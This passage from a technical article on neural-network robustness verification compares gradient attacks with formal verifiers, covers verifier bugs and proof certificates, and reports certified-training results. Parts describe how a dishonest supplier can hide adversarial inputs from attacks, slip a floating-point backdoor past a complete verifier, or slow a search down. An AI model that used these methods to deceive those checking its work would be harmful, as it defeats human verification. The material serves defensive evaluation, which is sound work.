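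The construction works as follows:

1. Draw 20 random points and give each a random label, 0 or 1. The balls around them must not overlap.
2. For ten of the points, choose a planted input x* near a corner of the ball. Every coordinate moves by between 98% and 100% of ε, up or down at random.
3. Train the network on the sum of two losses. The first makes it misclassify the planted inputs, and the second makes it classify the rest of each ball correctly.
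4. Attack the finished network, and keep only the planted inputs that no attack reveals.

For one planted input, the first loss is

max(0, m(x*) + 0.01).

The loss is zero once the margin at x* has fallen to −0.01, so it does not push the margin any lower. Zhou and colleagues avoided cross-entropy because it would keep lowering the margin, and a deep dip is easier for an attack to find.

The second loss is ordinary adversarial training. PGD, with up to 150 steps and 150 restarts, searches each ball for points with a low margin, and the network learns to classify them correctly. This second loss conflicts with the first. Training on the newest points tended to undo the network's robustness at older ones, so Zhou and colleagues kept the points from the last 300 rounds and trained on all of them.

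One test used 26 purpose-built networks, each with 10 to 75 input values, and 260 planted adversarial inputs. The networks misclassified all 260, as intended. Of these, 206 were missed by both AutoAttack and a PGD attack with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each.

Gradient-based attacks probably miss the surviving inputs because they lie so close to the decision boundary. On one network with 25 inputs and ε = 0.5, the planted inputs were on average 0.00026 from a point that the network classifies correctly. A cube extending that far in each direction would fill about 10^−82 of the ball's volume, although the actual adversarial region may extend further in some directions.

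Verifiers also found few of the planted inputs. Zhou and colleagues tested seven configurations of four verifiers, with 100 seconds per query. The verifier found no planted input in 42 of the 61 combinations of configuration and architecture that they could run. Most of these searches ended without an answer, and some returned false proofs because of software bugs.

### What the gap between 0 and 45 measures

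The 2026 competition used a new version of SoundnessBench with two networks and 60 instances. SuperSimple found none of the adversarial inputs and α,β-CROWN found 45, though not necessarily through tree search alone, because the tools also run attacks of different strength. n2v found 14 without proving any ball safe, which suggests that its attack found them. NeuralSAT and PyRAT found only 13 and 7, even though both can split queries into cases.

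The hardware also differed, since SuperSimple ran without a GPU. The team behind α,β-CROWN also proposed the benchmark, so they may have known better than others what kind of input to look for. Because of one wrong answer, α,β-CROWN still lost first place there to Vibecheck, which found 39. A cleaner test would run α,β-CROWN on the same instances with its tree search switched off.

BaB-Attack comes closer to such a test because it started from images on which strong attacks had already failed. It found adversarial examples for 88 of the 3,200 images, a much lower rate than 45 out of 60. SoundnessBench was built to contain adversarial examples that attacks miss, so it shows that large failures are possible but not how common they are.

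### What each method needs and proves

| | Gradient-based attack | Formal search |
|---|---|---|
| Time per input | usually seconds | from under a second to hours, and hard to predict |
| Network size | any network that one can run and differentiate | depends heavily on the network and on ε, and many queries stay open |
| Access | gradients | the full architecture and all weights |
| Activation functions | any with a useful gradient | ReLU in nearly all tools, others in some |
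| Norms | all the common ones, each with its own attack | mostly ℓ∞ |
| If it finds an adversarial input | the query is settled | the query is settled |
| If it finds none | nothing is proved | a proof that the ball is safe, or "unknown" |

On CIFAR-100 in the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN typically took about one second to find an adversarial input and often 19 to 25 seconds to prove that a ball contained none. Adversarial inputs found within a second probably came from the attack it runs first. Formal search therefore adds time mainly on robust images, where an attack alone would finish quickly but would not prove robustness.

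An attack needs less information about the network than a verifier does, and some attacks need only its outputs. Someone who can only query a model through an online service can't run a formal search on it, but could still use one of these black-box attacks. SobolBox, another competitor, works this way. It samples inputs evenly and then improves the most promising ones. This works well on ACAS Xu, which has five inputs. SobolBox found 42 of the 47 known counterexamples there, more than PGD did in SuperSimple. On safeNLP, which has 30 inputs, it found only 203 of 662. Its developer acknowledges that its "safe" answers are not proofs.

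Tjeng and colleagues' encoding is exact only for piecewise linear networks. These can include ReLUs, max pooling, which outputs the largest of several values, and the shortcut connections in residual networks. Smooth functions such as tanh need relaxations. *Automated machine learning for neural network verification* (König, 2025) compared eight complete verifiers. All eight handled ReLU, but only four handled sigmoid and three handled tanh.

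Activation functions can also hinder gradient-based attacks. The competition's traffic-sign networks use the sign function, whose derivative is zero wherever it exists, so plain PGD gets no useful gradient. α,β-CROWN found adversarial inputs for 36 of the 45 instances, Vibecheck for 22 and PyRAT for one. SuperSimple solved none, and no tool proved any instance safe.

Gradient-based attacks are easy to adapt to a new norm, because only the step and the projection change. A mixed-integer verifier needs a different type of solver to minimize an ℓ2 distance, because the objective becomes quadratic. However, Tjeng and colleagues' verifier can search more than norm balls. It can search any set made up of pieces with flat sides, such as all the images that a range of blurs can produce from one original.

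The computing effort measured in the competition also reflects tuning by experts. König points out that developers see the benchmarks beforehand and can adapt their tools to them, whereas most users would run a verifier with its default settings.

### When an attack is enough

For networks trained in good faith, the evidence mostly favors attacks over formal search. On the standard image benchmarks in 2026, a simple PGD baseline found nearly everything the best verifier found. In the ℓ∞ cases that Carlini and colleagues could solve, a good attack also came close to the optimum on average. A developer comparing two training methods, or looking for examples for further training, will usually get more from a strong attack on 10,000 images than from a formal search on 100.

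There are exceptions, such as the ACAS Xu networks and the MNIST network on which PGD missed 43% of the vulnerable images. None of these networks was designed to hide adversarial inputs. The MNIST result probably overstates the problem for current tools, because it came from an old attack and a very large ε. But a failed attack doesn't show whether a particular network is an exception. The standard benchmarks also leave some doubt, because α,β-CROWN could not resolve 40 of the 200 CIFAR-100 queries.

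Developers can also create the problem by accident, if they use an attack to decide when a network is good enough. The makers of one competition benchmark, for networks that predict power flows in an electricity grid, adjusted the size of the perturbation and the permitted error until a simple PGD attack found no violation. SuperSimple, which relies on PGD, found none either, but α,β-CROWN found violations in 6 of the 69 instances. In the same way, repeatedly changing a network until it passes the same attack selects for violations that the attack misses.

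The case for formal search is strongest when the network comes from someone with a reason to make it look robust. Tjeng and colleagues had already suggested that such a person could train the network so that as many adversarial inputs as possible lie at a distance just under ε. Zhou and colleagues showed that chosen inputs can be hidden from strong attacks, at least on a small scale, with networks that only had to fit 20 random points with random labels. Hiding an adversarial input may be harder in a large classifier that also has to be accurate on real images, and SoundnessBench does not test this.

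The main advantage of formal search here is that a sound verifier will not certify a ball containing an adversarial input, even if it fails to find that input. The verifiers in Zhou and colleagues' tests missed most of the planted inputs, but their "unknown" answers gave no false assurance. Someone relying on AutoAttack would have counted all 206 balls as robust.

A dishonest supplier could also try to make the search too slow to finish. Relusplitter, a tool behind another competition benchmark, rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has more unstable ReLUs. On this benchmark, SuperSimple's attack still found all 24 known adversarial inputs, but its simple bounds proved safety for only 28 of the 96 safe balls. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120 instances, so this trick does not stop the best verifiers from finishing within the time limits. But a buyer who accepts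 "unknown" as a pass gives the supplier an incentive to look for a trick that does. For an untrusted network, an unanswered query should therefore count as a failure, even though this will also reject some robust networks.

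## Checking that the answer is right

Anyone can check an adversarial input by running the network on it once and measuring its distance from the original. A claim that the ball is safe usually comes without a proof that others can check, so they have to trust the verifier. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer point out in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* that verifiers have more than 20,000 lines of code, and a mistake in any line that computes a bound can make an unsafe ball look safe.

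### When an adversarial input counts

Even the easy check needs a rule for borderline cases, because two programs that run the same network can round their results differently. Earlier editions of the verification competition therefore accepted counterexamples that violated the constraints by no more than a small fixed tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that the 2026 edition no longer allows this for inputs because a tolerance on the input enlarges the ball, which changes the question.

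For the two-input network at ε = 0.49999, the lowest margin in the ball is 1 − 2ε = 0.00002, so the ball is safe. But a tool that allows a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ on each coordinate could return (0.50009, 0), where the margin is −0.00018. One tool would then have a valid proof and another an accepted counterexample for what is supposedly the same query.

Under the 2026 rule, the input must satisfy the specification exactly. The organizers then run the network on it in a fixed environment (ONNX Runtime 1.26.0 on a CPU) and ignore any output values that the tool reported. There are three possible results:

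- If the computed output also satisfies the specification exactly, the counterexample is correct, and any tool that called the ball safe is wrong.
- If the output satisfies it only within 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets full points, but the result does not count against a tool that called the ball safe.
- Otherwise the counterexample is invalid.

At ε = 0.49999, the point (0.49999, 0) falls in the middle category because it lies in the ball and the wrong class scores only 0.00002 below the correct one. Two contradictory answers can therefore still both earn points, but a near miss can no longer overturn a valid proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed environment makes borderline results repeatable but that they still depend on the software, so another runtime might classify the same input differently.

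### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

Rounding is a bigger problem for safety claims. The proofs in earlier sections treat the network as a function on the real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, and round after every operation. In the common 64-bit format, which keeps about 16 decimal digits, computing 10²⁰ + 2020 − 10²⁰ from left to right gives 0, because 2020 is too small to change 10²⁰. If the computer subtracts 10²⁰ before adding 2020, the answer is 2020.

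Rounding can break a safety claim in two ways. The verifier's own rounding can produce a wrong bound for the exact network, meaning the network computed without rounding. Even a correct bound may not hold for the deployed network, which does round. Its rounding depends on the order of its additions, which varies between programs and sometimes between runs on the same machine. *TAO* (2025), on auditing neural-network computations, attributes this variation to parallel sums, merged operations and changes in scheduling.

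Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, turned these tiny differences into adversarial inputs. They attacked MIPVerify, the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues, on two small networks trained to be robust, one for MNIST and one for CIFAR-10. Their method starts from an image that MIPVerify has proved robust:

1. Darken the image until the proof only just holds. At this brightness MIPVerify still returns "safe", but reducing the brightness factor by less than 10⁻⁷ changes the answer.
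2. Use the verifier to find the point in the ball where the margin is lowest. It should be barely above zero.
3. Add random changes of at most 2 × 10⁻⁷ to patches of that point, staying inside the ball, and keep each change that lowers the margin as the deployed program computes it.

The last step works because rounding errors make the output jump irregularly under such changes, even when no ReLU switches. To make sure the results lay inside the ball, Jia and Rinard checked the distance in both 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic.

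They tested 32 images per dataset with five ways of computing the same convolutions. The table shows for how many images they found an adversarial input inside a ball that MIPVerify had certified as safe.

| Implementation | MNIST (of 32) | CIFAR-10 (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| CPU, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| CPU, default | 3 | 12 |
| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| GPU, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
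| GPU, Winograd | 7 | 25 |

That is 82 of 320 cases. Winograd convolution, a faster algorithm with larger rounding errors, was the easiest to attack. Many attacks failed because the verifier timed out before the search got close enough to the boundary.

This attack failed against the incomplete verifier CROWN. CROWN had proved 29 of the 32 original MNIST images robust, but its bounds were too loose to prove any of the darkened ones robust. Jia and Rinard still made it give a wrong proof by designing the network themselves. In their network, one class has a constant score of 10⁻⁷, and the other class's score comes from a ReLU whose input, in exact arithmetic, never rises above zero. CROWN merges the earlier layers into one and calculates that the ReLU stays off. The deployed network computes the layers one at a time, and for some inputs its rounding error switches the ReLU on and changes the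 class. This second attack succeeded on all five implementations.

### A backdoor that the verifier missed

Jia and Rinard's attack on MIPVerify needs an image that the verifier can only just prove robust. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, removed that restriction by building a network in which a single rounding error changes the answer completely.

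They started from an MNIST classifier and added a switch controlled by the top left pixel, which is black in every MNIST image. An added neuron outputs b, which is 0 when the pixel is black and 1 when its brightness exceeds 0.05. The switch is a ReLU that receives

10¹⁷·b − 10¹⁷ + 1.

When b = 1, the exact result is 1 and the switch is on. The deployed network adds the constant 1 last, so it also gets 1. If a solver adds the 1 to one of the huge numbers first, rounding removes the 1, the result is 0, and the switch seems to be permanently off. When the switch is on, the network adds one to its predicted digit, so a 3 becomes a 4.

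MIPVerify checked this network at ε = 0.1 and reported an adversarial error of 4.38%, the same as for the original network. The true figure was 100%, because changing one pixel by slightly more than 0.05 triggers the backdoor in any image. Zombori and colleagues also tested the switch on its own, with 8,500 combinations of settings and three solvers behind MIPVerify. All three missed the change of class every time.

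A weight of 10¹⁷ is easy to spot, so they replaced it with smaller weights, spread over 20 or 50 layers, that multiply to the same value. With 20 layers, the average weight is only about 7. At the smallest product they tried, 2⁵⁴, 92% to 99% of these networks fooled all three solvers. At every larger product, all of them did.

### Remedies, and what later work makes of them

As a simple defense, Zombori and colleagues propose changing every weight at random by up to one part in a billion before verification. The two huge terms then no longer cancel, and the difference between them is so large that the 1 is irrelevant. About half the time, the switch is permanently off, which makes the backdoor harmless. Otherwise the backdoor still works, but the verifier can detect it. In one such case, MIPVerify found the backdoor for 98.3% of test images. If the buyer deploys the altered copy, the approval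 is valid in both cases.

The original classifier kept its accuracy of 98.11%, and its verification results did not change for any test image, even with noise a thousand times larger. This suggests that rounding could change the verification result for very few ordinary images. For a network trained in good faith, certified accuracy is therefore probably about right despite rounding. But the noise defends only against this attack, and Zombori and colleagues expect that others exist.

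Jia and Rinard discuss more general remedies. The most tempting is to verify a slightly larger ball, or to require a margin slightly above zero. They warn that this guarantees nothing, because a supplier can rescale the scores so that a rounding error of 10⁻⁷ becomes a difference of 1. They also consider three more thorough approaches:

- **Exact arithmetic.** The solver would use fractions, as would the code that computes the bounds. The deployed network would have to be exact as well, and they knew of no deep learning library that offered this.
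- **Conservative rounding.** The verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, with enough room for the network's own rounding. The result holds only for the implementation it assumes, so switching to Winograd convolution or a lower-precision format can invalidate it.
- **Quantized networks.** If all weights and activations are multiples of fixed steps, and the steps are large compared with any rounding error, one can round each result to the nearest permitted value and remove the error completely. These networks are harder to train, and researchers have studied them less.

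Some verifiers already round conservatively. For example, Ladner and colleagues' competition report describes PyRAT as sound for floating-point arithmetic on CPUs. But Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, argue that this kind of soundness is not enough, because a verifier may correctly bound the network's output in exact arithmetic while the deployed network's output falls outside those bounds. They prove that this can happen even with interval analysis and its variants, which had seemed the safest methods. They conclude that none of the state-of-the-art verifiers they know of can guarantee the safety of a deployed network.

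Their argument leaves two solutions, both demanding. The verifier can cover every order of operations that the deployed system might use, or the operator can force the system to use one order. *TAO* describes libraries that make computations exactly repeatable, but they are considerably slower and harder to build. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses the gap for Lipschitz certificates.

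### Ordinary bugs

Verifiers can also make much simpler mistakes. Zhou and colleagues ran verifiers on SoundnessBench, where planted adversarial inputs make any claim of safety false, and three tools made such claims.

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both went wrong on networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces each small window of values with its mean. On one of these networks, both tools declared all nine unsafe balls safe when they split on ReLUs. When they split on inputs, α,β-CROWN declared six of the nine safe and NeuralSAT three. Both tools used the same library, auto_LiRPA, to compute bounds, and it assumed that the window always moves by its own width. When the windows overlapped, the library returned wrong bounds without any warning. Its developers have since fixed the bug. SuperSimple, the competition's baseline, also uses this library, so agreement between these tools is weaker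 evidence than it seems.

The 2023 version of Marabou made 29 false claims on three networks, one with tanh activations and two vision transformers. Its developers suspected that the connection to an outside solver was at fault, but nobody has established the cause. The same version had claimed to prove every instance of a vision transformer benchmark in the 2023 competition. No other tool could find a counterexample there, so the mistake did not show in the scores. Zhou and colleagues found no false claims from PyRAT or the 2024 version of Marabou, but neither could run the vision transformers.

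The 2026 competition report has a list of incorrect results for the regular track:

| Tool | Incorrect results or missing counterexamples | Instances solved |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 254 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 2,637 |
| nnenum | 58 | 1,378 |
| SuperSimple | 14 | 1,551 |
| ACT | 10 | 1,558 |
| SobolBox | 2 | 559 |
| CORA | 1 | 1,776 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 3,164 |

The count combines false claims of safety with claims of an adversarial input that the tool failed to back up. Only the first kind of error could lead someone to trust an unsafe network. Agate's developer blames a last-minute bug that corrupted the counterexamples the tool wrote out, which would be the second kind. The published totals don't separate the two for NeuralSAT or nnenum, so they don't show that NeuralSAT called 94 unsafe balls safe.

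The list can also miss errors because, when tools disagree, a claim of safety counts as wrong only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. SobolBox, for example, returned "safe" 204 times based on sampling, a method its own developer calls unsound, yet it has only two errors on the list. For benchmarks with answers known in advance, the organizers plan to explore scoring against those answers.

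### Vibecheck

Five of the thirteen tools have no errors on the list: PyRAT, NNV, n2v, Bright and Vibecheck. Vibecheck is the most surprising because a team at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent. It came second overall with 3,108 instances solved, 56 fewer than α,β-CROWN.

This shows that an AI agent, directed by people who know the field, can write a verifier that competes with one developed over many years of research. No other tool produced a valid counterexample to any of Vibecheck's 1,947 claims of safety in the regular track. That is better evidence of correctness than SobolBox's record, since Vibecheck made almost ten times as many claims. But it is evidence only about those answers, not about the code as a whole. The benchmarks were public during development, so a bug in handling a type of layer that none of them contains would not have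 shown up, much as the average pooling bug had gone unnoticed in α,β-CROWN.

Human authorship doesn't guarantee correct answers either. nnenum, an older verifier from the same university, has 58 entries on the list. But AI coding agents make it easier to produce a large verifier that no person has read closely, so it is more important that verifiers supply evidence others can check.

### Proofs that a small program can check

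Proving the code of a mature verifier correct is close to infeasible, according to *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025). Instead, the verifier can write out a proof certificate for each ball it declares safe, which a much smaller program, the proof checker, then checks. Bugs in the verifier can still prevent it from producing a valid certificate, but they can't make a correct checker accept an invalid one.

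For the two-input network at ε = 0.4, an adversarial input would need y1 + y2 > 1, where y1 and y2 are the outputs of the two ReLUs. The certificate for the five-node proof lists the splits and, for each final region, the multiples of the input limits that rule out y1 + y2 > 1.

| Region | What holds for the ReLUs | Input limits to add up | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| z1 ≤ 0 | y1 = 0, y2 ≤ 0.5·z2 + 0.4 | 0.5 × (x1 ≤ 0.4) and 0.5 × (−x2 ≤ 0.4) | y1 + y2 ≤ 0.8 |
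| z1 ≥ 0, z2 ≤ 0 | y1 = z1, y2 = 0 | 1 × (x1 ≤ 0.4) and 1 × (x2 ≤ 0.4) | y1 + y2 ≤ 0.8 |
| z1 ≥ 0, z2 ≥ 0 | y1 = z1, y2 = z2 | 2 × (x1 ≤ 0.4) | y1 + y2 ≤ 0.8 |

The checker only has to do the additions, because the verifier has already found these splits and multipliers by searching. Farkas' lemma, a standard theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution.

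*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) introduced such certificates for Marabou. The checker confirms that the certificate starts from the right query, then checks every split in the tree, every intermediate bound and the contradiction in every final region. If rounding has made the proof invalid in one region, the check fails there and the user gets a warning. A slower solver that produces its own proofs can then redo just that region.

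The checker has to be trustworthy too. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that Marabou's built-in checker is written in C++ and itself uses floating-point arithmetic. Researchers have formally verified one checker, but according to *PICID* (2025), it does not support basic optimizations that verifiers use, which limits it to small networks.

Certificates also take time and memory. They tend to be large, and *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a verifier has to switch off some of its optimizations while producing them. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) reduces their size by deleting facts that the verifier learned during the search but did not need for the final argument. The best method in the paper made proofs 37% to 82% smaller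 and checking 30% to 88% faster, but added 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time.

Only a handful of verifiers produce proofs, and the proof formats differ in detail. *PICID* writes its proofs in Alethe, an established format for SMT solvers, so that existing checkers can read them. *TorchLean* (2026) treats outside verifiers as untrusted and checks the bounds they export in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Its developers are still rebuilding the full α,β-CROWN method in Lean. The competition does not yet require certificates for claims of safety, although Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal.

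Certificates would prevent only some of the failures described above. A checker with exact arithmetic would reject any certificate for Zombori and colleagues' backdoored network, because the backdoor exists in the exact network. It would also catch the average pooling bug, provided that it derived the layer's behavior from the network file instead of relying on the verifier's description. It would not catch an adversarial input that exists only because of rounding in the deployed network, since the proof about the exact network can still be valid.

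### A checklist for a robustness claim

1. Find out exactly what the claim covers: the norm, ε, the scale of the inputs (0 to 1 or 0 to 255) and the set of original inputs. Check that the network classifies those originals correctly.
2. Check that the verified file is the one in use, including any processing before and after the network. Ask which hardware, library and number format the deployed system uses.
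3. If the claim is that an adversarial input exists, run it on the deployed system. Measure its distance with no tolerance, and treat it as borderline if the class changes between implementations.
4. If the claim is that a ball is safe, ask for the proved lower bound on the margin. Run the network on several implementations and compare their scores. If the bound is no larger than the differences, consider the query open.
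5. Ask for the verifier's exact version and look for bugs fixed since then. Test that version on a small network with the same kinds of layers and a planted adversarial input.
6. Run a strong attack on the balls reported safe.
7. Get a second verifier to confirm the result, and check that the two don't share a library for computing bounds.
8. Ask for a proof certificate. If there is one, run an independent checker on it, preferably one that uses exact arithmetic.
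9. If the supplier has a reason to cheat, don't rely on a large margin, because the supplier can rescale the scores. Add tiny random noise to the weights, verify the altered copy and deploy that copy.

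## Networks on which the search finishes

On many networks, a verifier runs out of time before it reaches a proof. Whether it finishes depends more on how many ReLUs are unstable within the ball than on the size of the network. Training has a large effect on that number, so developers who want proofs can train the network to have fewer unstable ReLUs.

### Unstable ReLUs and running time

A stable ReLU adds almost nothing to a verifier's work, since it needs neither a split nor a relaxation. In the two-input network, both ReLUs are unstable around (0, 0) at every ε. Around (0.4, 0) at ε = 0.05, however, their inputs stay between 0.3 and 0.5, so both are always on. The margin is then 1 − 2·x1 throughout the ball, and one calculation proves that it is at least 0.1.

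Tjeng and colleagues counted unstable ReLUs for five MNIST networks at ε = 0.1. The figures are averages per image.

| Network | Training | ReLUs | Unstable | Classes ruled out | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional | upper bound on the loss | 4,804 | 121 | 6.6 | 3.5 |
| Small convolutional | PGD | 4,804 | 546 | 3.1 | 136 |
| Large convolutional | upper bound on the loss | 48,064 | 312 | 6.9 | 46 |
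| Two hidden layers | PGD | 400 | 55 | 4.8 | 3.7 |
| One hidden layer | upper bound on the loss | 500 | 298 | 0 | 312 |

The first two networks have the same architecture and differ only in their training. The second has 4.5 times as many unstable ReLUs, and its queries took 39 times as long.

The number of unstable ReLUs doesn't fully explain how long the search takes. The large convolutional network and the one with 500 ReLUs both have about 300 unstable ones, yet the smaller network took almost seven times as long. The likely reason is that the verifier couldn't rule out any classes on the smaller network (fifth column). The verifier can rule out a class when the highest score it can reach in the ball is below the lowest score another class can reach there. That class can't win, so the solver can ignore it.

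Tjeng and colleagues suggested adding a term to the training loss that rewards stable ReLUs. They also found that networks with many zero weights were easier to verify.

### Certified training

Training for robustness aims to lower the worst-case loss, which is the highest loss that any input in the ball produces. Computing it exactly is as hard as answering the robustness query, so training methods use a bound instead. Adversarial training takes the loss at a point found by PGD, which can't exceed the worst case. Certified training takes an upper bound, usually from interval arithmetic, a method known in this setting as interval bound propagation (IBP). Hence

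L_PGD ≤ worst-case loss ≤ L_IBP.

With cross-entropy and two classes, the loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), so any lower bound on the margin gives an upper bound on the loss. For the two-input network at (0, 0) and ε = 0.4:

| Margin used | Value | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| At the original input | 1 | 0.31 |
| At the worst point, which PGD can find | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| Interval bound | −0.6 | 1.04 |

Certified training changes the weights to reduce the last figure. Suppose it subtracts 0.8 from the input of each ReLU. Then z1 and z2 both range from −1.6 to 0 in the ball, so both ReLUs stay off. The interval bound rises from −0.6 to 1 and is now exact, so the proof needs no splits.

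The same change shows why certified training reduces accuracy. At (0.6, 0.2) the original network had a margin of −0.2, but the altered one has a margin of 1, so it misclassifies the point if the point really belongs to the other class. Low interval bounds on the loss require a network that responds weakly to its inputs, which makes similar classes harder to separate. One of Tjeng and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks is an extreme case. It has 107,496 ReLUs, yet the verifier averaged only 15 seconds per image and left just 0.31% of the images undecided at ε = 8/255. However, the network misclassified 73% of the unaltered test images.

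Networks trained with linear relaxations have consistently done worse than those trained with intervals, even though linear relaxations give tighter upper bounds. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) cites an explanation by Jovanović and colleagues that the tighter bounds make the loss less continuous and harder to minimize. Even IBP training can be unstable, so it usually starts with ε = 0 and increases the radius gradually.

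### Mixing the two bounds

The most successful recent methods combine the lower and the upper bound. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, introduced MTL-IBP, which simply takes a weighted average:

L = (1 − α)·L_PGD + α·L_IBP.

At α = 0 this is adversarial training, and at α = 1 it is pure IBP training. In the example above, α = 0.5 gives a loss of 0.82. The average may be above or below the true worst-case loss, but later proofs are still sound because the verifier checks only the finished network.

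Standard accuracy, the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly, fell steadily as α increased. The α that gave the best compromise depended on ε. On CIFAR-10, De Palma and colleagues found that it was between 0.001 and 0.01 for ε = 2/255, but around 0.5 for ε = 8/255. Branch and bound can make up for loose bounds in a small ball, so a little IBP in training is enough there. It is less effective in a large ball, so training needs more IBP.

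They also found that, contrary to a common assumption, a closer approximation to the worst-case loss doesn't always give a better network. The best networks at 2/255 came from training with losses that overestimated the worst case, while the best at 8/255 came from losses that underestimated it.

SABR applies interval arithmetic to a small box around an adversarial input instead of to the whole ball. Widening the box has much the same effect as raising α. Melis and colleagues keep the IBP part of MTL-IBP but replace the PGD part. Their method, AD-CERT, first trains a "teacher" network on adversarial inputs, then trains a second network to give altered images the same class probabilities that the teacher gives the originals.

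### How much accuracy the best networks keep

The strongest results in the 2026 competition report come from six convolutional networks trained with MTL-IBP. Ladner and colleagues report each network's accuracy on 10,000 test images, with α,β-CROWN as the verifier and a limit of 1,000 seconds per query.

| Dataset and ε | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
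| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | normal width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | normal width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | normal width | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

Even the most accurate of these networks is much less accurate than an ordinarily trained network, which classifies well over 90% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. At 8/255, the network misclassifies more than 40% of unaltered images.

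These may not be the highest certified accuracies available. Melis and colleagues report state-of-the-art results for AD-CERT on several benchmarks. SortNet, an older design, is clearly ahead at 8/255, with 40.39% certified and 54.84% standard accuracy, but does much worse than the networks in the table at 2/255. It is not a ReLU network, and its architecture limits how much the output can change in response to an input change of a given ℓ∞ size.

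Certified accuracy for ReLU networks has improved unevenly. On TinyImageNet, it has risen by about six percentage points from 22.16%, the best result before De Palma and colleagues' work. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, plain IBP had already reached 34.97% in 2021, and the 2026 figure is only half a point higher, though standard accuracy rose from 48.94% to 57.19%.

Some of the apparent progress came from more careful tuning. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, gave four methods the same budget of 300 training runs per benchmark and looked for the best trade-offs between standard and certified accuracy. The older methods did much better than in their published results. At 8/255, all four methods contributed to the best set of trade-offs and differed only modestly.

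Kaulen and colleagues also examined the field's bad habit of choosing training settings by their results on the test set. When they chose the settings on separate images instead, every method they compared did worse. Each proof about a test image is still valid, but the published percentages overstate what to expect on new images. For their own main results, they still chose the settings on the test set to stay comparable with earlier work.

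### Sixty thousand queries and the hardest sixty

Certified training makes proofs easier, but some queries remain hard. Of the 60,000 queries used for the table, α,β-CROWN left 2,994 undecided after 1,000 seconds each, about 830 hours in total.

The wide CIFAR-10 network at 2/255 accounts for almost half of the undecided images. If all of its undecided images were robust, its robust accuracy would be 74.61%. The same calculation gives 72.62% for the network of normal width. The wide network could therefore be more robust, even though its certified accuracy is lower.

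Ladner and colleagues' competition included a benchmark built from these queries, Challenging Certified Training. Its designer sorted the queries for each network by how long α,β-CROWN had taken and drew a sample of ten:

| Earlier running time | Queries per network | Total |
|---|---|---|
| up to 10 seconds | 2 | 12 |
| 10 to 100 seconds | 2 | 12 |
| 100 to 1,000 seconds | 3 | 18 |
| undecided after 1,000 seconds | 3 | 18 |

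The competition allowed an average of six minutes for each of the 60 queries. α,β-CROWN won by deciding 38 of them, proving 27 balls safe and finding adversarial inputs in the other 11. Vibecheck proved 22 balls safe, NeuralSAT 16 and PyRAT 6. α,β-CROWN had already decided 42 of the 60 when it had 1,000 seconds for each, so its winning score is not evidence of progress on the 18 hardest.

Longer time limits also help little in comparing training methods. Kaulen and colleagues cut the limit on CIFAR-10 from 1,000 seconds to 100 and found the same set of best trade-offs. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, this reduced the total verification time from 1,311 hours to 208. They argue that the field should aim for networks that are quick to verify instead of raising time limits to gain a few more proofs.

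### Large networks and small transformers

The 2026 competition also shows how poorly the number of parameters predicts difficulty. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on five benchmarks.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Proved safe | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | about 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
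| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014, is the largest network in the competition. Its 18 queries range from changing a single pixel value to changing all 150,528. Vibecheck proved 16 of them, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT proved 15 each. Changing a single value affects only nearby units in the early layers, so most ReLUs there stay stable. The proofs for queries that change every value are more impressive, but 18 queries are too few to conclude that the search generally finishes on networks of this size.

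The lattice networks are easier to verify than their size suggests because they have only two inputs, whose ranges a verifier can split very finely. Some benchmarks deliberately use few inputs for this reason. One attaches an image generator to the network under test, so the verifier searches over five numbers that control the generated image instead of thousands of pixels. The combined networks have up to 68 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN decided 20 of the 21 queries. The proofs cover only images the generator can produce.

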